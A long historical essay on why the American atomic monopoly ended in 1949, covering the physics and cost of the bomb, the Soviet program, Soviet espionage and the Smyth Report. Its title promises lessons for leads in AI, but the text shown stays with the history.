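# Why the US Atomic Monopoly Lasted Only Four Years, and What It Suggests About Leads in AI

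## What the monopoly was and what building a bomb required

The American atomic monopoly was the period when only the United States had atomic bombs. It began on 16 July 1945, when the Manhattan Project, the US Army's wartime program to build the bomb, exploded a plutonium device at Alamogordo, New Mexico, in a test code-named Trinity. It ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb at Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan. The Soviets called the bomb RDS-1; Americans called the test Joe-1, after Joseph Stalin. The monopoly lasted four years, one month and 13 days, or three weeks less if counted from the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

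The monopoly ended several years earlier than American intelligence had expected. Soviet spies, American publications, uranium from occupied Germany and the scale of the Soviet effort are all plausible reasons. Judging between them requires a little physics, because physics determined what a rival had to learn and build.

### Fission, critical mass and the two routes

Fission happens when a neutron strikes a heavy atomic nucleus and splits it in two. The split releases energy and, on average, between two and three new neutrons. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered the process in uranium in December 1938 and published almost immediately. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw, within about a week of one another, that the new neutrons might split more nuclei, which would release more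 neutrons in a chain reaction. By late April 1939, Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had published a measurement showing that fission releases enough neutrons for this to work.

A chain reaction can be explosive because fissions multiply exponentially. If each fission leads on average to *k* others, there are *kⁿ* fissions after *n* generations. With *k* = 2, eighty generations give about 10²⁴ fissions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. With fast neutrons, eighty generations take about a millionth of a second. A reactor keeps the reaction steady by holding *k* at 1, whereas a bomb must keep *k* well above 1 until enough of the material has fissioned.

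Neutrons that escape through the surface of the metal lower *k*, and a small lump loses a larger share of them because it has more surface for its volume. The critical mass is the amount of metal at which enough neutrons stay inside to keep the reaction going. Early guesses ran to tons, which would have made a bomb useless as a weapon. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms might be enough if the metal was nearly pure uranium-235.

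Most of the expense of building a bomb comes from obtaining fissile material, either uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Natural uranium, as mined, contains only about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for an explosion. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are produced in different ways.

The uranium route requires separating uranium-235 from uranium-238. The two are chemically identical and differ in mass by a little over 1%, so every method has to exploit that small difference repeatedly. In gaseous diffusion, pumps force a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. In electromagnetic separation, magnets bend a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter ones take a tighter curve. Once a country has enough uranium-235, the bomb is fairly simple. A gun barrel fires one piece of uranium-235 into another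 so that together they exceed the critical mass, as in the Hiroshima bomb.

The plutonium route avoids separating isotopes. A reactor can run on natural uranium if a moderator, such as very pure graphite or heavy water, slows the neutrons, because slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235. Uranium-238 absorbs some of the neutrons and becomes plutonium-239, by way of short-lived neptunium. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can dissolve the spent fuel and extract the plutonium. A reactor built to make plutonium is called a production reactor.

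Plutonium is hard to detonate because some of the plutonium-239 in the reactor absorbs a second neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which is practically impossible to remove and which fissions spontaneously, releasing neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, those neutrons would start the chain reaction while the two pieces were still coming together. The metal would heat up and blow itself apart after only a small fraction had fissioned, which weapon designers call a fizzle. Plutonium therefore needs implosion, which makes it supercritical much faster than a gun can. Shaped explosive charges surround a ball of plutonium that is just too small to go critical, and they send a shock wave inward from all sides at once. The wave compresses the plutonium, and because the critical mass falls with the square of the density, doubling the density cuts the amount needed to a quarter. The charges have to fire almost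 simultaneously, the wave has to stay very nearly spherical, and a small neutron source at the centre has to start the reaction at the right instant. Ord doubts that the Americans could have managed it in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky.

The uranium bomb was easy to design, but its fuel was extremely expensive to produce. Plutonium was less expensive to produce, but a bomb that used it was harder to design. The United States was in a hurry and could afford the expense, so it built both types.

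### Three inputs

Ord sets these requirements out as a diagram of nested boxes. A country has to complete every box in a column, but only one of the boxes that sit side by side. For instance, a reactor needs both uranium and a moderator, which can be either graphite or heavy water. The three top-level requirements are the basic concepts, a major political commitment and the development of the bomb itself. Ord grades the boxes by difficulty, from steps that almost any major power could take in under a year to those that required the largest industrial project ever undertaken.

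To explain why the monopoly was short, it helps to regroup the boxes by what a latecomer has to obtain. The first input is knowledge, such as that a bomb needs fast neutrons, that reactors make plutonium, that lumps of uranium spaced through graphite will sustain a chain reaction when a uniform mixture will not, and how to build an implosion charge. The second is raw uranium. The third is industrial plant, meaning the separation works, production reactors and chemical factories that turn ore into fissile material. Political commitment supports the other boxes, because a government has to be committed to pay for ore and plant.

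A single error could hold up a national program for years, but it was easy to correct once somebody passed on the right answer. German and British physicists both mismeasured graphite, probably because their samples were impure, and ruled it out as a moderator. The Americans corrected the British, but the Germans never found the mistake and stayed dependent on scarce heavy water from Norway. The Americans ran their own program for about two years without considering a fast-neutron bomb, until the British told them about the idea.

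Uranium was different because every route to a bomb required it. Ord estimates that a graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes to start and a heavy-water reactor one or two, while the whole American plutonium program needed about 500 tonnes.

Some requirements fall into both categories. Reactor-grade graphite, for example, takes both know-how and a factory. Wellerstein (2013) points out in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that physicists in many countries understood the physics before 1945, though people tend to think of it as the secret, and that the chemistry, metallurgy and plant engineering were harder to come by. Some of the knowledge came only from building the plants.

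### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

American spending records show how large the last input was. The table uses the cost breakdown in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which covers spending through the end of 1945 in dollars not adjusted for inflation.

| Site or item | Purpose | Cost ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Uranium-235 by gaseous diffusion | 512 | 27% |
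| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Uranium-235 by electromagnetic separation | 478 | 25% |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | First-stage enrichment by thermal diffusion | 16 | 1% |
| Rest of Oak Ridge | Headquarters, utilities, pilot plutonium work | 183 | 10% |
| Hanford | Plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | Mostly uranium, also graphite and fluorine | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | Design of the bombs | 74 | 4% |
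| Research and development | | 70 | 4% |
| Overhead and heavy-water plants | | 64 | 3% |
| **Total** | | **1,890** | **100%** |

The three enrichment plants and Hanford took 74% of the Manhattan Project's money. Including the rest of Oak Ridge, which existed mainly to serve the enrichment plants, the share is 84%; Wellerstein gives a round figure of 80%. Los Alamos, the laboratory that most histories of the bomb focus on, took 4%. Its director, Oppenheimer, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Nearly three quarters of the spending was on facilities and equipment rather than day-to-day operation, so the United States was paying for a production system that could keep making bombs after the first few.

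Ord's own total, to the end of August 1945, is $1.83 billion. It includes $76 million for adapting and crewing the bombers, a figure Brookings appears to give in 1996 dollars, so the total is probably a little high, but not by enough to matter much here.

The contractors' workforce peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000, almost one in a thousand people in the United States. Turnover was heavy, and around half a million people worked on the project at some point. Even so, the country could afford it easily. At its peak in 1944, the project took about 0.4% of national output, and Ord calculates that the whole program cost as much as nine days of the war.

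The United States did nearly all of this in three years. Until September 1942, a poorly run committee led the American effort, which had spent about $15 million. General Leslie Groves then took over, with first call on materials and more than a hundred times the money, and the United States had a bomb less than three years later. Given that pace, the Soviet Union's taking four years to catch up seems less remarkable, at least if it could match the American effort.

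The small share of the budget spent on research doesn't mean a rival could have done without it, though. Scientists were cheap to employ but very hard to find, so a rival would have had more trouble recruiting them than paying them. The United States had them partly because Hitler had driven so many out of Europe. Ord cites the Atomic Heritage Foundation's estimate that between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists took part.

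### The Soviet project before August 1945

The Soviet Union had plenty of physicists. Most of those who later mattered came from the Leningrad Physico-Technical Institute, where Abram Ioffe had made nuclear research the central activity in 1934 and Igor Kurchatov ran the nuclear department. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, rank prewar Soviet nuclear physics with the best in the world. They have an interest in saying so, since they work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory, but the historian David Holloway, who wrote the standard account of the Soviet bomb, rates it nearly as highly. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), he judges that Soviet physicists had worked out much of what an explosive chain reaction would need by the time of the German invasion.

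Two results support his view. In 1940 Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak, working under Kurchatov, found that their instrument kept registering fissions in uranium after they had removed the neutron source. They had discovered spontaneous fission, the effect that later ruled out a plutonium gun. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated the critical mass of a uranium bomb at 10 kilograms. Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* that they built on a paper Peierls had published openly, and that their figure was very close to the 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) in the British report of July 1941 that persuaded Churchill to go ahead. The Soviet paper went unpublished because Germany had invaded.

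Soviet physicists also lacked some of the knowledge and materials they needed. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, Kurchatov told a conference in 1940 that ordinary uranium with heavy water was one of two promising paths to a reactor, but he paired carbon with enriched uranium. Ord says that Soviet physicists considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, and so concluded that any reactor would need enriched uranium. That seems too sweeping, though they did make this mistake about graphite. The country also had no heavy-water production and very little uranium, so it is hard to see how Soviet physicists could have achieved a chain reaction before 1942, as Petrzhak later claimed they might have without the war.

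The invasion of June 1941 stopped nearly all of this work. Kurchatov went to the Black Sea to protect warships against magnetic mines, and Flyorov went to an air force academy to train as an engineer. In 1942 Flyorov sent Kurchatov pages of calculations on a fast-neutron bomb, with a sketch of a gun-type design. He got no answer and wrote to Stalin. If the West got the bomb first, he warned, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of having abandoned the research. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, though popular accounts say he read it and ordered the project to begin. Holloway gives more weight to intelligence about German work on the bomb.

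On 28 September 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, the State Committee of Defence (1942) ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research, set up a special laboratory and report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The order also called for a thermal-diffusion apparatus by New Year's Day, but a progress report from February, the Council of the People's Commissars' *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352 cc* (1943), records that only a draft design existed.

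That same month the government put Kurchatov in charge, and his Laboratory No. 2 was founded in April 1943. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, he started with 20 kilograms of uranium, one gram of radium, two lathes, 30,000 roubles and some floor space. In July he asked for the country to accumulate 100 tons of uranium over the next two years. The government approved a plan for 500 kilograms of the metal in 1944, about a hundredth of what Ord estimates a graphite reactor needed. The laboratory had 100 staff that year, including support workers. In September 1944 its cyclotron, a particle accelerator, began producing traces of plutonium, enough for a chemist to study.

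Four days after the cyclotron started, Kurchatov wrote to Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, about the "colossal development" of the work abroad and asked for more support. He complained that the Soviet position was worst in raw materials and isotope separation. Beria took over the project that December and work sped up somewhat, but in May 1945 he and Kurchatov asked Stalin for only 400 more people for the laboratory. In his interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Holloway puts the whole Soviet effort in early 1945 at a thousand people or fewer. The American contractors had employed more than a hundred times as many at their peak.

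In the summer of 1945, the Soviet Union had able physicists and, through its spies, a good deal of the American design. It had hardly any uranium and, Holloway says, did not know where more would come from. It had none of the plant, and Stalin ordered a crash program only after Hiroshima. Four years later it had a bomb. If knowledge was the last of the three inputs to arrive, the spies and the American publications explain the date, and better secrecy might have delayed the bomb considerably. If uranium was last, the date depended on mines and who controlled them. If the plant was last, the date depended on when Stalin gave his order, and Washington could have done little to change it by keeping more secrets.

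## The bomb design that Soviet spies delivered

Between 1941 and 1945, Soviet spies sent Moscow the findings of a British study on whether a bomb was feasible, a large part of the Manhattan Project's secret research and a description of the Nagasaki bomb. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer of RDS-1, the first Soviet bomb, later acknowledged that it was a copy of the Nagasaki bomb. The spies may not have brought the Soviet bomb forward by many years, however, because stolen knowledge saves time only if the work would otherwise have had to wait for it. For much of the 1940s, Soviet physicists were waiting for uranium and plutonium.

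The table lists the main deliveries. Most of it comes from Ord, who relies largely on the historian Richard Rhodes. The entry on spontaneous fission comes from David Holloway's interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

| Date | Source | What Moscow received |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | John Cairncross, British government | Summary of the MAUD report, the British study of a uranium bomb |
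| March 1943 | Possibly Klaus Fuchs, British program | Reactors can run on natural uranium and will make plutonium, which would work in a bomb |
| Spring 1943 | "Perseus", never firmly identified | 237 abstracts or summaries of secret research papers |
| October 1944 | Theodore Hall, Los Alamos | Implosion; how to purify plutonium |
| From late 1944 | Fuchs, by then at Los Alamos | Plutonium's spontaneous fission |
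| September 1945 | David Greenglass, Los Alamos | The explosive charges and the initiator |
| October 1945 | Fuchs | Very detailed description of the implosion bomb |
| Probably 1945 | George Koval, Oak Ridge | The initiator |

### The British report

Cairncross was private secretary to a minister and had access to secret war files. The summary he sent in September 1941 reached Moscow in October. It covered the work of a British committee of physicists who had judged Frisch and Peierls's idea of a uranium bomb practicable. The head of the American uranium committee had filed his copy of the British committee's report without showing it to his scientists. As a result, the Soviet government had the British findings at about the same time as American physicists or, Ord thinks, perhaps slightly earlier.

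The physics would not have surprised Zeldovich and Khariton, who had calculated almost the same critical mass themselves. The new information was that another country's physicists expected to have a bomb within a few years and had estimated its cost. The committee thought that a plant able to supply ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but Ord reckons that the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much. The committee's estimate of the operating cost per bomb was too low by a factor of about 70. Anyone in Moscow who believed these figures would have thought a bomb much more affordable than it was.

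For about a year nobody acted on the report. The German army was driving on Moscow, and a weapon that might be ready in three years was no help. Beria also suspected a trap. Cairncross was one of the Cambridge Five, a group of Britons spying for the Soviets, and according to Holloway their material was so good that Beria wondered whether British intelligence was planting it. He put the matter to Stalin only in the autumn of 1942, after his intelligence chief had compiled a detailed analysis of the foreign work.

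Kurchatov first saw the file that October or November. He concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought, and that the British authors clearly knew what they were doing. On 27 November he sent a report to Vyacheslav Molotov, who oversaw the project for the government. As Kovalchuk and colleagues recount, he proposed that a special committee of leading scientists, chaired by Molotov, run the work. Kurchatov lacked the means to do much with what he had learned until nearly three years later, when Stalin set up a special committee in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

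### The plutonium route

The intelligence that arrived in early 1943 changed the direction of Soviet research. Soviet physicists had thought that a graphite reactor would need enriched uranium, but in March they learned that the Americans and British were working on reactors fuelled with natural uranium. This showed them their mistake, and knowing that the problem had a solution was nearly as useful as having the solution. According to Ord, they began to consider non-uniform mixtures and almost immediately thought of spacing lumps of uranium through the moderator.

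Scattered remarks in the same papers suggested that the products of a reactor might replace uranium-235 in a bomb. Kurchatov took these up in a memorandum of 22 March 1943 to Mikhail Pervukhin, a deputy head of government. He had gone back to recent American articles in the *Physical Review* on elements heavier than uranium. One, from 1940, reported that Edwin McMillan's group had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Neptunium decays into plutonium, so the article contained half of the route to a plutonium bomb. It had been in print for almost three years, but apparently no Soviet physicist had seen its significance.

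To Kurchatov, the plutonium route meant he might not have to separate isotopes at all. He told Pervukhin that the intelligence was of "enormous, invaluable importance", as quoted by Chernyshev (2025), who works at the weapons laboratory that built RDS-1.

Soviet physicists would probably have thought of plutonium eventually. Between May 1940 and early 1941, American, German and British physicists each worked out that it should fuel a bomb, though none of them had any at the time. But the German invasion scattered the Soviet Union's nuclear physicists just after that, and in 1943 Kurchatov had very few people to spare for rediscovering the idea. The Soviet Union was the only country in the race to learn of it by spying.

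The source of the March material is uncertain, though Ord names Fuchs, with a question mark. Fuchs, a German refugee, had joined the British program in May 1941 and was still in Britain in early 1943. British physicists had already worked out the case for plutonium, so he could have known of it without seeing any American papers. Even less is known about "Perseus", the source of the 237 abstracts. The abstracts covered isotope separation, reactor design, plutonium and the chemistry of uranium, which made them a guide to what the Americans considered worth studying.

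The flow of intelligence increased after that. In September 1944, while complaining to Beria about the state of the Soviet project, Kurchatov mentioned that he had spent the past month on a new batch of 3,000 pages. Ord cites a later Soviet estimate of 10,000 typewritten pages in all. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, passed documents and samples, including purified uranium-235, which no Soviet plant could yet make.

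### Implosion

In the summer of 1944, Los Alamos measured reactor-made plutonium and discovered that its plutonium-240 ruled out a gun-type bomb. The laboratory had to reorganize around implosion. The Soviet Union had no reactor, and its cyclotron produced only traces of plutonium, starting in September. Fuchs, who had moved to Los Alamos in August with a team of British scientists, told the Soviets about the problem, which Holloway says was "totally new to them".

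This warning may have helped the Soviets more than the blueprints that followed. Without it, their designers could easily have prepared a plutonium gun, as the Americans had, and discovered the flaw only when their own reactors had produced enough plutonium to test. Los Alamos, with extraordinary talent and an almost unlimited budget, needed about a year after discovering the flaw to build a working implosion bomb. Kurchatov's experimental reactor, which started up in December 1946, might have exposed the problem before the production reactors did, so the Soviet delay could have been shorter than a year. It would still have come late in the program, when there was little time to make it up.

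Several people then reported on implosion. Ord credits Hall, the youngest physicist at Los Alamos, with a detailed description of the implosion bomb in October 1944. The laboratory was nine months from its test and had not settled the design, so Hall can't have described the finished weapon. Elsewhere in the same study, Ord says the Soviets learned in March 1945, from an unknown source, that implosion could be a useful technique. Either Hall's account was less detailed than Ord's summary suggests, or it took months to reach somebody who could use it.

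Greenglass was a machinist who worked on the explosive lenses, the shaped charges used in implosion. In September 1945 he handed over details of the lenses and of the initiator, the neutron source at the centre of the plutonium. His drawings were crude, but he knew the parts from handling them.

Fuchs, a theoretical physicist with wide access, could explain them. By October 1945 Moscow had his highly detailed account of the bomb's construction. Before the Trinity test, Soviet agents had also reported that the Americans would explode a plutonium device on about 10 July 1945, with an expected yield equal to 5,000 tons of TNT. The test took place on 16 July, and the yield was about four times that estimate.

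The evidence about Koval is the weakest. He was an American citizen whom the Soviets had recruited by 1939, while he was living in the Soviet Union, and in 1944 he became a radiation officer at Oak Ridge. Ord says that he passed on details of the initiator, "probably in 1945", and possibly other things. Koval's name became public only in 2007. Much of the published information about Soviet military intelligence's agents comes from people with an interest in its reputation. Chernyshev, for example, says that four of the agents were made Heroes of Russia thanks to a colonel in that service who researched their work and campaigned for them. This doesn't show that the story about Koval is wrong, but Greenglass and Fuchs also described the initiator, so the history of RDS-1 looks much the same without him.

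### Why wartime security failed

Most of the precautions at Los Alamos guarded against outsiders, but the people who gave away the design worked there. Physicists were so scarce that the Manhattan Project could not be very choosy. Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party in 1932. He reached Los Alamos as a member of the British mission, after three years of secret work in Britain and the United States.

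The Soviets had also started recruiting long before the bomb existed. Ord cites an American student at Cambridge who recalled that about a quarter of the 600 members of the university's Socialist Society belonged to communist cells. Recruits from such circles spied out of conviction. Soviet handlers found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than money, and agents were often disgusted even by an offer to pay for their time. That would have made the spies harder to catch, since they had no unexplained income.

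The Soviet Union was also an ally, so an American or British scientist who passed it a secret in 1944 could tell himself that he was helping to defeat Hitler. The United States was already sending the Soviets enormous quantities of goods and industrial information under Lend-Lease, its wartime aid program. Soviet officials openly asked for reactor materials, including a kilogram of pure uranium. The United States agreed, but made sure the uranium was impure. The stolen papers, which the Soviets called "Super Lend-Lease", left from the same airfield as the official shipments.

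Ord estimates that key ideas leaked two months to two years after someone had them. He concedes that the conditions were unusual, since no other country spied on its rivals' atomic work nearly as successfully as the Soviet Union did. Fuchs went undetected until after the Soviet test and confessed in 1950.

### Checking what the spies sent

Very few Soviet scientists knew where the information came from. With permission, Kurchatov could show deputies the papers on their own part of the work, and Khariton saw some of the material on the bomb. Many of the others assumed that a second secret group was working on the same problems. Holloway says that Kurchatov's great reputation for scientific intuition often rested on the intelligence he had just read.

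Because of the secrecy, Soviet physicists had to repeat a lot of work. A physicist could not justify a number by citing a spy in New Mexico, so his team had to calculate or measure it again. Fear of deception and ordinary scientific caution were also reasons to check. As early as March 1943, Kurchatov thought some of the conclusions in the foreign material were dubious or poorly supported, including some on important points.

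He checked the intelligence against Soviet results and, where he could, against other intelligence. The reports on implosion were well suited to this because Hall and Fuchs had made them separately, and neither knew that the other was a spy. Their accounts agreed, and Greenglass's was consistent with theirs. Anyone planting false information would have had to get matching versions to all three.

Kovalchuk and colleagues overstate their case when they say the intelligence would have been useless without Soviet calculations to back it up. They work at the institute that Kurchatov founded, so they have reason to stress the calculations. The news that natural-uranium reactors were possible was useful immediately. Their argument is stronger for technical details, such as how to extract plutonium. Boris Kurchatov, Igor's brother, studied the chemistry of plutonium using traces produced in the cyclotron,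 and drew up the first recommendations for extracting it on an industrial scale. A stolen account of the American process could guide him, but someone still had to make a process work with Soviet chemicals and equipment.

Checking could catch errors and lies, but it helped less where the Americans had made a poor choice. Kurchatov was surprised that Western physicists preferred gaseous diffusion to the centrifuge, which separates isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. But the Soviet Union also put its main effort into diffusion, ran into trouble, and according to Holloway had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. After the war, small teams in both countries made centrifuges work and found them about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord thinks this could have happened during the war, because the missing improvements were fairly minor. Early Soviet centrifuges also had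 problems, so it would be unfair to blame the stolen papers for the decision, although the American example did favor the less efficient method.

### Why RDS-1 was a copy

In the spring of 1946, Khariton took charge of the new weapons laboratory at Sarov, a closed town east of Moscow. The Soviets were already working on their own design, but they put it aside because relations with the United States were getting worse and the American design had worked. Khariton told The Independent, "It was decided we should first build a bomb we already knew would work." Soviet scientists disagreed about this. RDS-1 was probably not an exact copy, since copying every detail would have cost more than adapting the design to Soviet parts.

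Copying also made sense because plutonium was scarce. Chernyshev puts the Soviet stock at the end of 1949 at 19 kilograms, enough for about three bombs of the American design, which needed about 6 kilograms each. A failed test would have wasted a large share of what the country had spent years producing.

The scientists also had personal reasons for caution, and a copy of the American bomb was the design most likely to satisfy Beria. A story circulated that he had drawn up a list of punishments in case the test failed, and that after it succeeded he used the same list to award medals, so the men marked for execution became Heroes of Socialist Labor. Nobody has found such a list, and Holloway doubts that it existed, but he thinks the story captures how the scientists saw their position. After the explosion, Beria drove straight to Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had watched the American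 tests in the Pacific in 1946, and asked whether this one had looked the same.

In 1951 the Soviets tested RDS-2, an implosion bomb of their own design that was lighter and more powerful than RDS-1. Soviet designers therefore did not need American plans to make a working bomb, although RDS-2 benefited from what they had learned in building RDS-1.

The hydrogen bomb offers something closer to an experiment on how much espionage helped. In 1948 Fuchs, back in Britain, passed on what Los Alamos had known two years earlier about the "Super", Edward Teller's proposal for a bomb of almost unlimited power. The Soviet government gave this material to a group under Zeldovich but withheld it from another under Igor Tamm, which included Andrei Sakharov. Sakharov proposed a different design, with alternating layers of fissile material and fusion fuel, and the Soviet Union tested it in August 1953 at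 about 400 kilotons. The early version of the Super that Fuchs had described never worked for anyone. The spies had been luckier in 1945 because the Americans had already tested the bomb whose plans they stole.

### How much time the spies saved

Most estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviets fall between one and two years. Ord reports that Rhodes says two. Kovalchuk and colleagues say about one but don't show how they got that figure. In his interview, Holloway says only that the Soviets could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly. After the Soviet collapse, former intelligence officers in Russia publicly claimed much of the credit for the bomb, and the physicists objected. In *The Khariton version* (1993), Khariton and Smirnov reject the idea that Soviet intelligence, rather than Soviet physicists, was responsible for the bomb.

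Rhodes's figure of two years rests mainly on when the Soviets learned about plutonium. Spies told them about it in March 1943. Rhodes reasons that without the spies, they would have had to wait another 29 months, until August 1945, when the American government described the plutonium route in the Smyth Report, its public account of the project. His figure therefore assumes that each month of early knowledge brought the bomb almost a month closer.

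That is hard to believe, because for most of those 29 months Kurchatov had at most about a hundred staff and far too little uranium for a reactor. Chernyshev argues that even if Stalin had ordered a crash program before August 1945, the bomb would hardly have come much sooner, because the country lacked the ore. If a crash program could not have sped up the bomb much in those years, the idea of plutonium can't have done so either. Chernyshev calls intelligence paramount up to 1945 and Soviet efforts paramount afterwards. He would naturally like his own laboratory's work to be decisive, but the uranium shortage was real.

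The head start still helped. By the time Stalin gave the order, Kurchatov's laboratory knew it wanted a natural-uranium reactor, had been working on pure graphite, and had begun to study the chemistry of plutonium. Starting this work from the Smyth Report would have taken months, perhaps as much as a year, though some of that time would have passed anyway while the laboratory waited for uranium.

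The Smyth Report left out implosion, so the Soviets could not have learned that design from it. Without intelligence from Los Alamos, they could have fallen back on a uranium gun, which is easy to design. Holloway thinks they would have built one first if they had had the material, but they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. They could also have relied on their own implosion work, which gave them RDS-2 that same year. Both alternatives suggest a delay of about two years.

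Two years is still probably too long. With nothing to copy, Khariton's team would have worked on its own design from the start, and enrichment might have received a larger share of the money. The designers also had time to spare, because their laboratory opened in 1946 and delays at the first production reactor left them without plutonium for a bomb until 1949. Even if they had needed two extra years to design an implosion bomb, most of that time would not have delayed the program. The danger is that they might have spent that time on a plutonium gun, which is why Fuchs's warning about spontaneous fission matters so much.

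The historian Michael Gordin has suggested that checking the intelligence may have used up whatever time it saved, and that the Soviets really gained certainty. He may well be right about the bomb design, since a team waiting for plutonium can repeat an American calculation without delaying the project, and being given the answer saves it little time. His argument fits the 1943 intelligence less well, because learning that natural uranium would work in a reactor took no time and reopened a line of research that the Soviet physicists had closed.

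Knowing that the design worked did not make the Soviet program noticeably more economical. Kovalchuk and colleagues say that the intelligence saved resources, but Holloway points out that the Soviet Union, like the United States, pursued every route to fissile material at once. Stalin wanted a bomb quickly and was not trying to save money. The certainty mattered most to Khariton, who could risk his scarce plutonium, and possibly his life, on a design that had already worked.

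The spies probably saved the Soviet Union about a year, or possibly two if Soviet physicists would have been slow to find the problem with plutonium-240. On that estimate, the monopoly would have lasted five or six years without them. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of a working bomb by October 1945 but still needed another three years and ten months to build one. The Americans had taken less than three years from Groves's appointment to the Trinity test, even though they had to invent the design.

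## What the United States published: the Smyth Report and proof that a bomb worked

Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a history of the Manhattan Project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on it. It soon became known as the Smyth Report. Anyone could now read which methods had produced fissile material and roughly how they worked, information that Soviet spies had spent several years gathering. The bombing of Hiroshima had already proved the more basic point that an atomic bomb could work.

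### Groves's reasons for publishing

In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth recalls discussing a public report in the autumn of 1943 with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, and James Conant, the president of Harvard. In March 1944 the project's leaders asked Smyth to write one. Some of the report's supporters wanted to reveal as much as possible, because they thought citizens could not judge policy on a weapon they knew nothing about. Others, including Groves, wanted to reveal as little as possible.

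Groves expected thousands of people to leave the project after the war and start talking. An official account would give them a clear limit. They could repeat anything in it, but Groves warned in his foreword that they risked prosecution if they went further. He also told Smyth to name more of the participants. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, explains that Groves worried that scientists and contractors who felt cheated of credit might give away secrets while claiming it.

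The limit seems to have been useful in at least one case. Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet spymaster, claimed that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had helped the Soviet project. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Bohr gave the Soviets little more than the published report.

Smyth at first wrote with little regard for secrecy and expected to make cuts later. He then agreed on rules with Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be of real use to American scientists. It also had to meet one of four further conditions:

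- competent scientists already knew it;
- they could deduce it once they knew that the project had succeeded;
- it had no real bearing on making bombs;
- fifteen people in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year.

These rules favored physics over engineering, because a college laboratory can measure how uranium absorbs neutrons but can't build a diffusion plant. Groves wanted the metallurgy and much of the chemistry left out because an average scientist could not get the materials needed for that work. Smyth admitted to Oppenheimer that he was "not entirely clear" how to apply this test.

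James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, could not see why the Americans wanted to publish anything, and the draft alarmed him. Groves and Conant persuaded him that a report might be necessary to protect the most important facts. Truman approved it on 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing. The War Department let radio stations use it from 9 p.m. on 11 August and newspapers from 12 August, which is probably why sources give both dates for its publication.

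### What the report contained

The table draws on the accounts by Ord, Smyth and Wellerstein.

| Subject | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | The separation methods, and which ones had worked | The design of the diffusion barriers |
| Reactors | How they work and how the Americans developed them | The part xenon played in nearly stopping Hanford |
| Plutonium | How reactors make it, and its use in bombs | Metallurgy and much of the chemistry |
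| The bomb | Critical mass; a vague account of the gun design | Implosion |

Smyth also described the main sites and the scale of the effort. Groves thought newspaper readers could piece together this general picture anyway, and he guarded the details more closely.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought the general picture was the more dangerous part. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011) quotes his complaint that the report showed "the road along which any other nations will have to travel". American spending supports his view. The United States had spent nearly a billion dollars on two large uranium plants that used different methods, partly because nobody could be sure in advance which would work. Readers of the Smyth Report learned that both had worked. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who worked on the French bomb, said that nothing was more important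 in a large research program than knowing which approaches could succeed. He still thought the Americans had been wise to publish, because complete silence would have led to leaks.

In his 1962 article, Smyth defended the report by saying that scientists everywhere had known the basic principles by 1940, and had even expected reactors to produce plutonium that would behave like uranium-235. He overstated what others knew, since Soviet physicists had learned of the plutonium route only from spies. A country without spies would have learned a great deal from the report.

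The report could also have misled such a country. In April 1945 Oppenheimer had sent Smyth a long set of corrections, many about how Los Alamos came to adopt implosion. The censors removed the entire subject. The published chapter on Los Alamos hardly goes past April 1943, when the laboratory still expected to use plutonium in a gun-type bomb. A reader with no other source might reasonably have planned to build a plutonium gun, which would have fizzled.

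### The Russian edition

Soviet printers had typeset a translation by mid-November 1945, and a publishing house for railway literature issued about 30,000 copies at the end of January 1946. Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 15-11*, follow the historian Paul Josephson in dating the Russian edition to late 1946. The January date fits better with Alexander Solzhenitsyn's account in *The Gulag Archipelago*. He says he read the report over two nights in a labor camp, then lectured on it to his cellmates in a Moscow prison in the summer of 1946. He remembered the book as having come out that spring.

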